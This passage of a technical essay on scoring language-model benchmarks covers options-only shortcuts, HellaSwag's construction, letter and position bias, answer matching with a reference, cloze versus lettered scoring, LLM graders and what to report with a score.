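| OLMo 2 32B, log-likelihood | 87 | 65 | 67 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, written choice | 92 | 70 | 70 |
| OLMo 2 32B, written choice | 86 | 50 | 54 |

The log-likelihoods are averages per token. For the written choice, the model saw all four endings and wrote the number of one.

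To interpret such scores, suppose a model gets 75% with the question and 45% without it, and guessing gets 25%. It is 50 points above chance with the question and 20 points above chance without it, so 20 of the 50 points are available from the options alone. With k options, the share is:

$$\text{share} = \frac{A_{\text{options only}} - 1/k}{A_{\text{full}} - 1/k}$$

This is 37 of 59 points (63%) for Qwen 2.5 32B scored by log-likelihood, and 25 of 61 points (41%) for OLMo's written choices.

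The model may still have used the passage when it had it, just as a student who could guess an exam answer from its length may still have worked it out. Chizhov and colleagues found that about 68% of predictions stayed the same without the passage, and concluded that it played no decisive role in those cases. But two fairly accurate sets of answers will often match, however the model reached them. If Qwen's successes with and without the passage were independent, about 54% of its answers would still match, compared with the 71% that did.

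Stronger evidence comes from changing how a model can use the text. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) tested 21 small open models on reading comprehension. Accuracy averaged 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options. It averaged 54.5% when the passage came last, almost the same as with no passage, so the models left most of the passage unused in that order. These models process each token using only the text before it, so their internal representation of an option can't include information from a later passage. Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy to 62.8%.

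The options alone help a model much more on some benchmarks than on others. Chizhov and colleagues found that without the question, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on PIQA, a two-option test about everyday physical tasks, fell only from 86.4% to 77.1%. On Winogrande, where the options are single words, it fell to 49.8%, which is chance. But that drop was also small, because Gemma got only 58.9% on Winogrande with the question.

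### How HellaSwag got its wrong endings

HellaSwag's predecessor, SWAG, had the same problem. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, a 2018 Google model, on SWAG, and it largely learned to distinguish human writing from machine writing. Its accuracy was 86.7% with the context, 74.8% without it, and 60.4% when they also shuffled the words within each ending.

To make this harder, Zellers and colleagues built HellaSwag by adversarial filtering:

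1. A better language model, the first GPT, writes many wrong endings for each passage.
2. BERT trains on part of the data to tell the real endings from the generated ones.
3. On the rest of the data, the program replaces wrong endings that BERT easily detects with ones that it finds harder.
4. The program splits the data again and repeats the process until BERT's accuracy stops falling.

Crowd workers then rated the endings, and Zellers and colleagues replaced any machine-written ones that seemed realistic. In the finished test, people scored 95.6% and BERT 47.3%.

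The method selects endings that are absurd to people but not to BERT. A later model with a better grasp of English can detect the absurdity too, often without the passage. The human check makes this more likely because it removes realistic endings that might also be correct. A good distractor needs to seem realistic when read without the passage.

Chizhov and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's validation set for faults. It classified 85.1% as having at least one implausible wrong ending, such as one that recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" for a car. In 3.2% of questions the correct ending was illogical, and in 8.0% more than one ending was correct. For example, in a passage about removing roof shingles, a man is sitting on a roof, and the endings in which he rips off tiles or pulls up roofing both continue the passage well.

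These rates are rough, because two people who checked 100 questions agreed only 40% of the time on whether an ending was implausible, and hardly agreed on which other endings were also correct. Gemini also found language mistakes in the wrong endings of 68.6% of questions, compared with 24.1% for correct endings. But each question has three wrong endings. If every ending had a 24.1% chance of a mistake, about 56% of questions would have at least one wrong ending with a mistake, so the difference in quality is smaller than it looks.

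Faulty questions don't always inflate scores. Llama 3.2 1B got 62% overall but only 47% where the correct ending was illogical.

### Shortcuts and sensible guesses

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) looked for clues more thoroughly in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on questions it hadn't trained on.

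| Benchmark | Expected from guessing | Options only, after training |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, revised version | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |

The trained model got 87% on HellaSwag and did even better on GoldenSwag, although Chizhov and colleagues had selected that subset in 2025 to reduce HellaSwag's faults. In MMLU-Pro, GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the additional wrong options. One MMLU-Pro question asks for a change in entropy, and the correct answer, "0", is the only option without a unit.

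This training shows that the options contain usable patterns, but it doesn't show that an ordinary model uses them. Without the training, the same Qwen3 model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options.

Models can sometimes reason their way to the right option without seeing the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options and read 180 of their chains of reasoning. In some, the model relied on superficial clues, such as choosing the "messiest" number. In others, it recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements, or guessed what the question was and answered it. When models guessed the question on ARC, the guess matched the real one in 83% of the cases they got right and 9% of those they got wrong.

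Written reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when models saw the question, but in only 15 when they saw just the options. Models therefore seem to gain more from reasoning about the question than about the options. The written reasoning may not show how a model chose, although it passed several checks, including whether it mentioned clues that the researchers had planted.

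One question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, with a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as options. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced "car engine" with "gas stove", which is also correct, Gemini no longer chose the right answer from the options alone.

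*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a later audit of 12 benchmarks, tried to exclude successes in which a model had worked out the question from the options. Three models answer from the options alone and then guess the question. An item counts as having a shortcut if they pick the right answer but guess the wrong question. Requiring a wrong guess reduced the shortcut rate on TruthfulQA from 83% to 6%. Memory may explain part of that drop, because the audit also found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online, and a model that has memorised a question can recover it from the options. Recovering a memorised question isn't evidence of understanding, even though it doesn't depend on a clue in the wording.

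### Reasoning before or after seeing the options

Options can help even when the model uses the question properly. If the question asks for a number x with x³ + x = 30, and the options are 2, 3, 4 and 5, a model can check each one and find that 3 works without solving the equation. It can also eliminate wrong options and guess among the rest. If it eliminates two of the four options on every question, it will score 50% on average.

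Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured this kind of help with 27 models on 15 benchmarks. They compared accuracy with options, A_MC, with accuracy in free generation, A_FT, and allowed for lucky guesses:

$$E = A_{\text{MC}} - \left(A_{\text{FT}} + \frac{1 - A_{\text{FT}}}{k}\right)$$

The part in brackets is the score of a model that answers what it can without seeing the options and guesses the rest. Suppose a model gets 60% in free generation and 90% with four options. Guessing on the remaining 40% of questions would raise its score from 60% to 70%, so the options contributed another 20 points.

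Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they answered freely. In the cases where a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them, it had worked out a slightly wrong result and chosen the nearest option only about 23% of the time.

The gap may be partly due to grading. A program checked the free-form answers by strict rules, so it may have rejected some correct ones because of their form, which can't happen when the model answers by choosing a letter.

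The point at which the model saw the options made a large difference. If it reasoned first, then saw the options and could reply only with a letter, its multiple-choice score was a good guide to how well it answered without options. This setup is hard to enforce with most reasoning models because they start reasoning again when the options appear.

Raman and colleagues also tried replacing one option with a statement that no other option is correct, and this statement was true in one of every k questions. Most models lost 2 to 15 points, because eliminating the weakest options no longer guarantees that the right answer is among those left. Adding more and harder distractors worked less reliably. When they weren't shown the question, nearly all models exploited MMLU-Pro's ten options less than MMLU's four, but two Mistral models exploited them more.

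### Preferences for letters and positions

A model can also favour an option for its letter or its place in the list. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models of the time by moving every correct answer to the same letter. These are some of the accuracies on MMLU, in percent:

| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
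|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

LLaMA 30B beats GPT-3.5 if the answer is always A and loses by almost 20 points if it is always D.

Zheng and colleagues separated the effect of letters from that of positions by removing the letters or shuffling them (for example, to B, D, A, C). For GPT-3.5, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four letters was 5.5 points originally, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. Its bias therefore came mostly from the letters. Position mattered more for some other models.

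They also proposed a correction. It assumes that the probability of a letter d is proportional to a general preference for that letter times the model's real belief in the option o beside it:

$$P_{\text{observed}}(d) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(d) \times P_{\text{belief}}(o)$$

An evaluator can estimate the preference by rotating the options on a small sample of questions, then divide it out of the model's probabilities. This doesn't require an answer key. If a model gives A and B equal probability on a question but generally favours A by 60 to 40, the corrected probabilities are 40% for A and 60% for B.

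This problem has become much smaller in the strongest models. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found no position bias in eight models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Shuffling the options changed the result on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions for leading models and 25% to 30% for small models. In the small models, about as many answers became right as became wrong, which suggests unstable guessing more than a preference for one position.

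*PageRecall* (2026) describes a question-answering system that still favored option D, choosing it on 22 of 50 questions, about twice as often as expected. Asking each question in three different orders and taking a majority vote raised accuracy on a separate set from 85.4% to 90.2%, a difference of only two answers.

If the correct answers are spread evenly across the letters, a model's preference for one letter usually adds errors instead of inflating its score. But *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports that nearly all the models it tested put the correct answer at D too rarely when writing test questions. A model that also avoids D when answering could get an inflated score on such a test.

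Choosing the same answer regardless of the order of the options doesn't prove that a model knows the answer either. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) points out that a model can be consistently wrong.

### Comparing written answers with a reference

Chandak and colleagues recommend removing the options. In their method, answer matching, the model receives only the question and writes an answer. A second model then receives the question, that answer and the correct answer, and decides whether the two answers match. The second model only needs to recognise a paraphrase or an equivalent number, not solve the problem.

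They first tested this on the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems whose written answers a program can check by fixed rules. They measured how closely each method's results matched the program's on which questions Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly, using Scott's π, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Method | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |
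| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judging each option separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 grades without the correct answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B matches with the correct answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matches with the correct answer | 0.98 |

A small model given the correct answer graded responses better than a model several hundred times larger that wasn't given it. Chandak and colleagues also compared the evaluation methods with human grading on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. Recent models that checked whether a response matched the correct answer agreed with a person about as well as two people agreed with each other. Multiple-choice scoring agreed with human grading much less.

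The low figure for multiple choice shows that it is a poor guide to which questions a model can answer unaided. It doesn't mean that multiple choice graded the choices incorrectly, because the comparison takes success at free generation as the truth, and choosing from options is a different and usually easier task. About 85% of the disagreements on MATH were questions that Qwen got right with options and wrong without them.

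The choice of method also changed the models' rankings. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose when they had to write their answers, while Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro. On GPQA-Diamond, which had seemed nearly solved, accuracy dropped by more than 20 points across models, and the best model scored about 60%. Answer matching didn't cost more than multiple choice, because the models wrote longer responses when they had options to consider.

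Answer matching works only for questions that make sense without their options and have one correct answer, though that answer can be worded in different ways. Filtering out other questions removed more than half the set and left a higher proportion of science and mathematics questions. Chandak and colleagues also didn't test whether a model could get undeserved credit from the matcher by giving vague answers or listing several possibilities.

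### Can good distractors make selection a fair test?

Selection is a real ability that some tasks require, such as choosing the best of several proposed solutions. Eliminating a false option can also take knowledge, since a model has to have learned something about rabbits to reject "rabbits eat mice". The objection is to treating a selection score as a measure of how well a model answers without options. Raman and colleagues cite a study of real chatbot conversations in which only 7.2% of requests resembled multiple-choice questions.

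Shortcuts may also affect the ranking of models less than they affect each model's score. When the BenchMarker audit removed questions with shortcuts, the ranking of ten models stayed the same. Removing questions with at least two writing errors moved some models by two places, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first. Clues in the options can raise every model's score without changing the ranking, although Chandak and colleagues' results show that removing the options can change it.

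A fair distractor should be well written, similar to the correct answer in length and kind, and wrong only because of what the question asks. Exam writers already follow rules like these, and the audit found far fewer writing errors in questions from student exams than in those written by crowd workers or models.

Repairing a benchmark is difficult. According to the audit, the share of questions in which a supposedly wrong option was correct rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro. In one question about how much an atomic number changes, the correct answer is "zero", but a language model added "does not change" as a wrong option. When three models edited TruthfulQA to correct its writing errors, they introduced new ones in more than half of the questions.

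A benchmark can block options-only shortcuts completely by pairing questions that have the same options but different answers. For example, it could ask for Australia's capital and for its largest city, each time with Canberra and Sydney as the options. Any fixed rule that uses only the options picks the same city twice and gets exactly one question right. A model has to use the question to get both right, though it still only has to choose between two cities.

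## How should a benchmark be scored?

Qian and colleagues ranked six Norwegian base models twice, once by the number of correct answers under cloze scoring and once by the probability of the correct letter under lettered scoring. The second ranking also combined the tasks differently. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of −0.6, so they disagreed on 12 of the 15 pairs of models. The models had the same size and design and differed only in their training text, so the scoring method would have decided which text looked best.

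The right method depends on what the score is for. Likelihood scoring works well for base models during training and for comparing pairs of sentences. Benchmarks should have finished assistants write their answers, and every model in a comparison should write them under the same conditions.

### Tracking a base model during training

To choose a training text for a large model, developers often train a small model on each candidate text and compare the results. Small base models can't reliably follow instructions, so developers learn little from their written answers. Likelihood scoring doesn't depend on instructions. It also takes little compute because the model generates no text, and the evaluator doesn't need a program to extract answers.

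Counting correct answers can hide progress at this stage. Suppose a model partway through training gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.45 and "Canberra" 0.20, and further training raises "Canberra" to 0.36. The model gets the question wrong both times. A continuous measure such as bits per byte does register the change. For a correct answer y to a question x, it is:

$$\text{bits per byte} = -\frac{\log_2 P(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}$$

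"Canberra" has eight bytes, so its score falls from 0.29 to 0.18 (lower is better). *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, uses this measure for small training runs and a separate set of tests for large ones.

But bits per byte ignores the distractors. If "Sydney" had risen to 0.50 at the same time, the score would have improved just as much. The measure may reward familiarity with a subject as well as correct answers. *DataDecide* (2025) compared ways of using small models to predict which training text would be best for a large one. At most small scales, the total probability of all the options, right and wrong, was about as useful as the probability of the correct answer. *DataDecide* suggests that a high total shows the model has learned from text on the subject. Accuracy tended to become the better predictor once the small models used more than about a tenth of the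 large model's computing budget.

Some benchmarks are too noisy for these decisions however they are scored. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 training texts and counted how many pairs ranked in the same order for small models as for models with 1 billion parameters. It also divided the spread of scores between models by how much one model's score fluctuated near the end of training. Benchmarks with a higher ratio predicted the larger models' rankings more reliably, with a correlation of 0.79. On ARC Challenge, one model's accuracy varied by 1.7 points over its last 30 saved versions, so a one-point gap between two training texts is weak evidence that one is better.

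Qian and colleagues recommend cloze scoring and the probability of the correct answer for models with 2 billion parameters. Lettered scoring and accuracy became more competitive in models with at least 7 billion parameters. Five solved examples and several wordings of the prompt helped at both sizes.

### Choosing between cloze and lettered scoring

*OLMES* collected published results on ARC Challenge, including these accuracies in percent:

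| Model | Cloze scoring | Lettered scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.4 | 67.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.2 | 78.6 |

All six results use 25 solved examples, and developers publish both kinds under the same name, "25-shot ARC-Challenge". Llama 3 8B is either level with Llama 2 13B or 11 points ahead, depending on which results are compared.

*OLMES* sets a standard for ten multiple-choice benchmarks. It fixes the prompt wording, five solved examples for each benchmark, and the correction for cloze scoring. The evaluator runs each benchmark in both multiple-choice and cloze formats and reports the higher score. The standard prescribes PMI for ARC Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, whose answers often contain unexpected words, and division by the number of characters in the answer for five others. The remaining two get no correction. One of these is BoolQ,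 where dividing by characters would slightly favour "yes" over "no".

With both formats, one benchmark can test weak and strong models. The eight weakest of the 15 models that *OLMES* tested were near chance on ARC Challenge with letters but above it with cloze scoring. Llama 3 70B got 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with cloze scoring. The format that gives the higher score can also change during training. OLMo 7B stayed at chance on lettered MMLU questions until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, and then its lettered score overtook its cloze score. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes later models in the series, also follows the OLMES standard.

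The drawback is that two models' scores can come from different formats. Under *OLMES*, Llama 2 13B leads Llama 2 7B by 13.1 points on ARC Challenge, but the larger model's score comes from the lettered format and the smaller one's from the cloze format. When both use cloze, as in the results above, the lead is 6.3 points, so much of the larger gap seems to come from the larger model's ability to use a list of options. That ability is real, but a reader who wants to compare the models' knowledge of science needs to see each model's score in both formats.

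The better format also depends on the task. *Models Know Models Best* gives these average accuracies for 22 models without solved examples:

| Benchmark | Lettered | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 77.8 | 41.5 |
| MMLU | 63.6 | 40.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4 | 39.7 |
| HellaSwag | 34.4 | 70.8 |
| PIQA | 60.3 | 78.0 |
| WinoGrande | 58.1 | 65.6 |

Cloze scoring did better on the last three, which involve continuing or completing a text. *Models Know Models Best* attributes this to these tasks resembling the models' training. The prompt may also have contributed, since the paper's HellaSwag prompt gave the passage and the lettered endings without telling the model to choose one, whereas the *OLMES* prompt includes "Choose the best continuation". Cloze scoring doesn't always do better on such tasks. In Chizhov and colleagues' tests, Qwen 2.5 32B did better on HellaSwag when it wrote its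 choice.

*Models Know Models Best* proposes a classifier that picks a format for each question, which raised accuracy. But the classifier's input includes the index of the answer, so the choice of format can depend on the answer key. A fixed rule for each benchmark is safer for comparing models.

### Testing linguistic knowledge with pairs of sentences

An evaluator can test whether a model has learned a grammatical rule by comparing the probabilities it assigns to two sentences that differ only in whether they follow the rule. This works for base models of any size and doesn't require them to understand words such as "grammatical". Asking the model which sentence is grammatical works poorly for small models, which often choose whichever sentence comes first.

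The design of the pairs determines what the comparison measures. After "The keys to the cabinet", the evaluator can compare just the probabilities of "are" and "is", so that the rest of the sentence doesn't dilute the difference. But a model might give "is" a higher probability because it is common. Adding the reverse case, "The key to the cabinets", controls for this, because a model that always gives "is" the higher probability gets only one of the two right.

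In other pairs, the evaluator can score words that are the same in both sentences, as in COPA Flipped. For example, one sentence might be "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy is too big", and the other might end "because the suitcase is too big". The evaluator would score only "is too big" in each. *OLMES* uses this design for WinoGrande, so that benchmark needs no length correction.

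These tests show which sentence a model assigns a higher probability. That is weaker evidence about what is true or possible, as the example of the guest and the medication showed. It is also worth asking larger instruction-tuned models directly, with the sentences in both orders, since this worked better in some of Pasternak's tests.

### Comparing finished assistants

Likelihoods are a poor basis for comparing assistants. They leave out a reasoning model's written reasoning, they can depend more on style than on content when answers are long, and they often aren't available for closed models.

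CompMath-MCQ, the benchmark by Raimondi and colleagues, illustrates the last problem. It has 1,500 questions on graduate-level computational mathematics, each with three options. For open models, the evaluation software computed the length-normalised log-likelihood of each option's text. Closed models received all three options and had to write the number of one in a specified format, and any other reply counted as wrong. These are four of the eight results:

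| Model | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | Log-likelihood | 89.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Written label | 86.5% |
| GPT-5 | Written label | 90.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Written label | 90.9% |

The table can't establish Raimondi and colleagues' conclusion that Qwen3-Coder approaches the closed models' performance. The closed models could compare the options, and a reasoning model could work through the problem before writing its label, but they could also lose points for formatting. The open model didn't face that risk, but the wording of the options could affect its score. We don't know which of these effects is largest, so we can't tell which group the procedure favoured. The 1.5-point gap between Qwen3-Coder and Claude would be hard to interpret in any case, because the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.1 points.

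Raimondi and colleagues prefer likelihoods where available because they avoid extraction errors and random variation between runs. Those are good reasons to use likelihoods when comparing open models with each other. When a benchmark compares open models with closed ones, both should write labels.

For most factual questions, the best way to compare models is to remove the answer options and check each model's written answer against a reference. Some questions, such as "Which of these is a renewable energy source?", make sense only with their options. For these, every model should get the same list and the same opportunity to reason, and should write its choice.

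### Alternatives to one point per correct answer

Accuracy gives a lucky guess the same credit as a confident correct answer. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested six alternative scoring schemes from educational testing on 31 models, using 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. In the table, n is the number of options. The last column shows how closely each scheme's ranking of the models on ARC matched the ranking by accuracy.

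| Scheme | What the model does | Points | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative marking | Chooses an option or abstains | 1 if right, −1/(n − 1) if wrong, 0 for abstaining | 0.94 |
| Elimination | Lists the options it rejects | Share of distractors rejected, or 0 if it rejects the correct option | 0.80 |
| Elimination with penalties | Lists the options it rejects | 1/(n − 1) per distractor, −1 for the correct option | 0.80 |
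| Confidence marking | Chooses an option and states low, medium or high confidence | 1, 2 or 3 if right; 0, −2 or −6 if wrong | 0.95 |
| Point allocation | Gives each option a probability | Depends on how close the probabilities are to the truth | 0.86 |
| Answer until correct | Tries again each time it is wrong | (r − 1)/(n − 1), with r options left when it is right | 0.86 |

Rewording the ordinary prompt gave a correlation of 0.93, so negative marking and confidence marking changed the ranking no more than rewording did. The other four schemes changed it more.

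*Check The Scoreboard* also compared the rankings with those on LLM Arena, a website where users vote for the answers they prefer. Answer-until-correct scoring was often the best predictor of users' preferences. In a follow-up on ARC with some of the models, its correlation with the Arena ranking was 0.86, compared with 0.79 for accuracy. Letting a model review its answer once, without telling it whether it was wrong, gave a slightly higher correlation, 0.89. Being able to reconsider an answer may therefore matter more to users than accuracy on the first try.

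This supports using the scheme to predict which assistant people will like. It is weaker evidence that the scheme measures correctness, because people can prefer an answer for its style, as workers often did in West and colleagues' experiment.

Answer-until-correct scoring can also separate models with similar accuracy. On SuperGPQA, GPT-5.2 had an accuracy of 39.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 36.4%, but with repeated attempts they scored 83.0 and 29.1 out of 100. Claude's drop is odd, because a correct first answer earns full marks under both schemes and further attempts can only add points. The new prompt or its output format must have affected Claude's answers. Formatting may also explain why Llama 3.1 70B scored 0 on ARC with point allocation while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.8.

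The scheme's scores also aren't comparable with ordinary accuracy, because someone who tries four options in random order averages 50 points out of 100. Repeated attempts use far more input tokens too, with a median of 45,695 on SuperGPQA compared with 1,602 for a single attempt.

### Estimating what a user will receive

Users ask questions in their own words and get written answers, so a test meant to estimate what they will receive should use the same conditions. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) did this for clinicians who search patient records. They asked 14 open models 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients, with two wordings of each question.

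The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, answered 95.3% of the questions correctly in free text. The models' accuracy was similar with multiple-choice questions, which also provided probabilities for checking how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy. In this case, a selection test would have been a reasonable guide to average performance. But the average left out much of what a clinician would want to know:

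- 2.9% of the best model's responses contained a clinically significant error.
- In 0.96% of responses, one wording of a question produced a correct answer and the other a clinically significant error.
- On one question, whether a patient had received a certain kind of treatment before surgery, accuracy ranged from 4.7% to 98.7% across models.

A model's score also depends on how many attempts the benchmark allows. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly each time. If the benchmark gives credit when any of five independent attempts is correct, the model has a 92% chance of getting credit (1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92). That figure is useful if a program can check the attempts and keep a correct one, but a user who asks once still has a 40% chance of a correct answer. To measure what users receive, an evaluator should sample several answers with the product's settings and average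 their scores.

### When a model grades the answers

Free generation usually needs a grader, and using a model as the grader requires at least one more run per answer. With answer matching, this can take little compute, because even a small model can grade well.

Graders without a reference answer tend to accept too many wrong answers, according to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026). Graders that rely on references alone can reject a correct answer because it is less specific than the reference or missing from it. Averaging several graders' scores doesn't fix a mistake that they all make, and such mistakes may be common. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger, more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. The paper also notes that graders can favour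 longer answers, answers in a certain position and their own answers.

The instructions given to an LLM grader can greatly change the scores. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) compared models' marks on computer science exams with the average marks from human graders. With neutral instructions, Mistral Small 24B was off by an average of 3.6 marks. With strict instructions, it was off by 27.3 and gave 99% of the exams a total of zero. GLM-4 32B's error rose from 2.2 to 8.9 marks.

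Style affects grading most when there is no single correct answer. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that writing style strongly affected two models' grades for essays but had little effect in mathematics and programming. The mathematics result is weak evidence of reliable grading, because both models gave nearly full marks to most of the answers and their grades had almost no correlation with human ones.

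We can calculate how grading errors affect a benchmark score. If a model's true accuracy is a, and the grader accepts a share s of its correct answers and a share f of its wrong ones, then:

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a s + (1 - a) f$$

Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly and the grader accepts 95% of their correct answers. If the grader also accepts 5% of the first model's wrong answers, that model scores 77%. If it accepts 25% of the second model's wrong answers because they are more plausible, the second model scores 81% despite being no more accurate.

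A larger benchmark doesn't remove this kind of error. Evaluators can estimate s and f by having people grade a random sample of each model's answers, then solve the equation for a. They need a separate sample for each model because differences in f between models can cause errors, as in the example.

### What evaluation software does by default

The LM Evaluation Harness, the library that Biderman and colleagues describe, can apply several methods to one set of questions. Its guide to lm-evaluation-harness' *Prompt Formats* lists four built-in options:

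| Format | What the model receives | What the program scores |
|---|---|---|
| mcqa | The question and lettered options | The probability of each letter |
| cloze | The question | The probability of each option's text |
| generate | The question and lettered options | The letter in the written reply |
| cot | The question and an instruction to reason step by step | The final answer in the written reply |

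A user can switch formats by adding a few characters to the benchmark's name in the command, so the benchmark's name and the software version aren't enough to identify the test.

By default, multiple-choice tasks in lm-evaluation-harness report both "acc", which uses the summed log-likelihood, and "acc_norm", which corrects for length. Evaluators should decide in advance which one to use. Generation tasks have no default measure. If a user requests several answers, the library scores only the first by default, as its *Scoring & Metrics* explains.

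In lm-evaluation-harness, "acc" can refer to two tests. With several options, the model is scored as correct if the right option has the highest log-likelihood. With only one string to score, the test is whether greedy decoding would have produced that string. In the earlier example, "Canberra" would pass the first test if the only other option were "Perth", but it would fail the second because "Sydney" was the most probable continuation.

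Input to instruction-tuned models usually needs a chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. The lm-evaluation-harness library has separate settings for the template and any general instructions to the model, as described in *Chat Templates*. So two people can run the same questions on the same model but give it different input.

### What to report with a score

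There is no settled standard for reporting these choices. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology invited comments on a draft guide until March 2026. Its announcement, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". At a minimum, a published score should come with:

- the format, the exact prompt and the number of solved examples
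- whether the model saw the options
- the normalisation rule, and whether the evaluator chose it before seeing the results
- the score expected from guessing
- the options-only score, if the test has options
- whether the model could reason first, and how many answers the evaluator sampled
- the grader, its instructions and its error rate on a sample that people checked
- the statistical uncertainty of the score

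The table below lists the main experimental designs, what each can show and what it leaves uncertain.

| Design | Claim it can support | Remaining confound |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per byte of the correct answer | Training has made the correct answer more probable | Familiarity with the subject or style |
| Cloze scoring | The model gives the right option a higher score than the distractors | Length, word frequency and surface form competition |
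| Lettered scoring | The model can select the right option from a list | Preferences for letters, and clues in the options |
| The better of cloze and lettered scoring | The model can do the task in at least one format | Different models' scores may come from different formats |
| Sentence pairs | The model finds the correct sentence more probable | Frequency and relatedness of the words that differ |
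| Options-only control | The options alone reveal some of the answers | The model may use other information when it has the question |
| Same options with two different questions | The model uses the question | It may still succeed by elimination |
| Moving the options to every position | The choice doesn't depend on the order | The model may be consistently wrong |
| Selection among the model's own answers | The model can recognise its better answers | Few questions may have both right and wrong answers |
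| Verification of true and false answers | The model can tell them apart | It may solve the problem again, and the false answers may be easy to reject |
| Flawed solutions with right answers | The model checks the reasoning as well as the result | Graders may disagree about what counts as a flaw |
| Written reasoning switched on and off | Reasoning changes the result for this model | The effect may come from longer output or a different format |
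| Answer until correct | The model can use feedback about mistakes | Elimination and formatting also affect the score |
| Free generation, matched to a reference | The model can produce the answer without options | Errors by the matcher, and gaps in the reference |
| Free generation, graded without a reference | The grader finds the answer acceptable | Plausible mistakes, style and errors that both models share |
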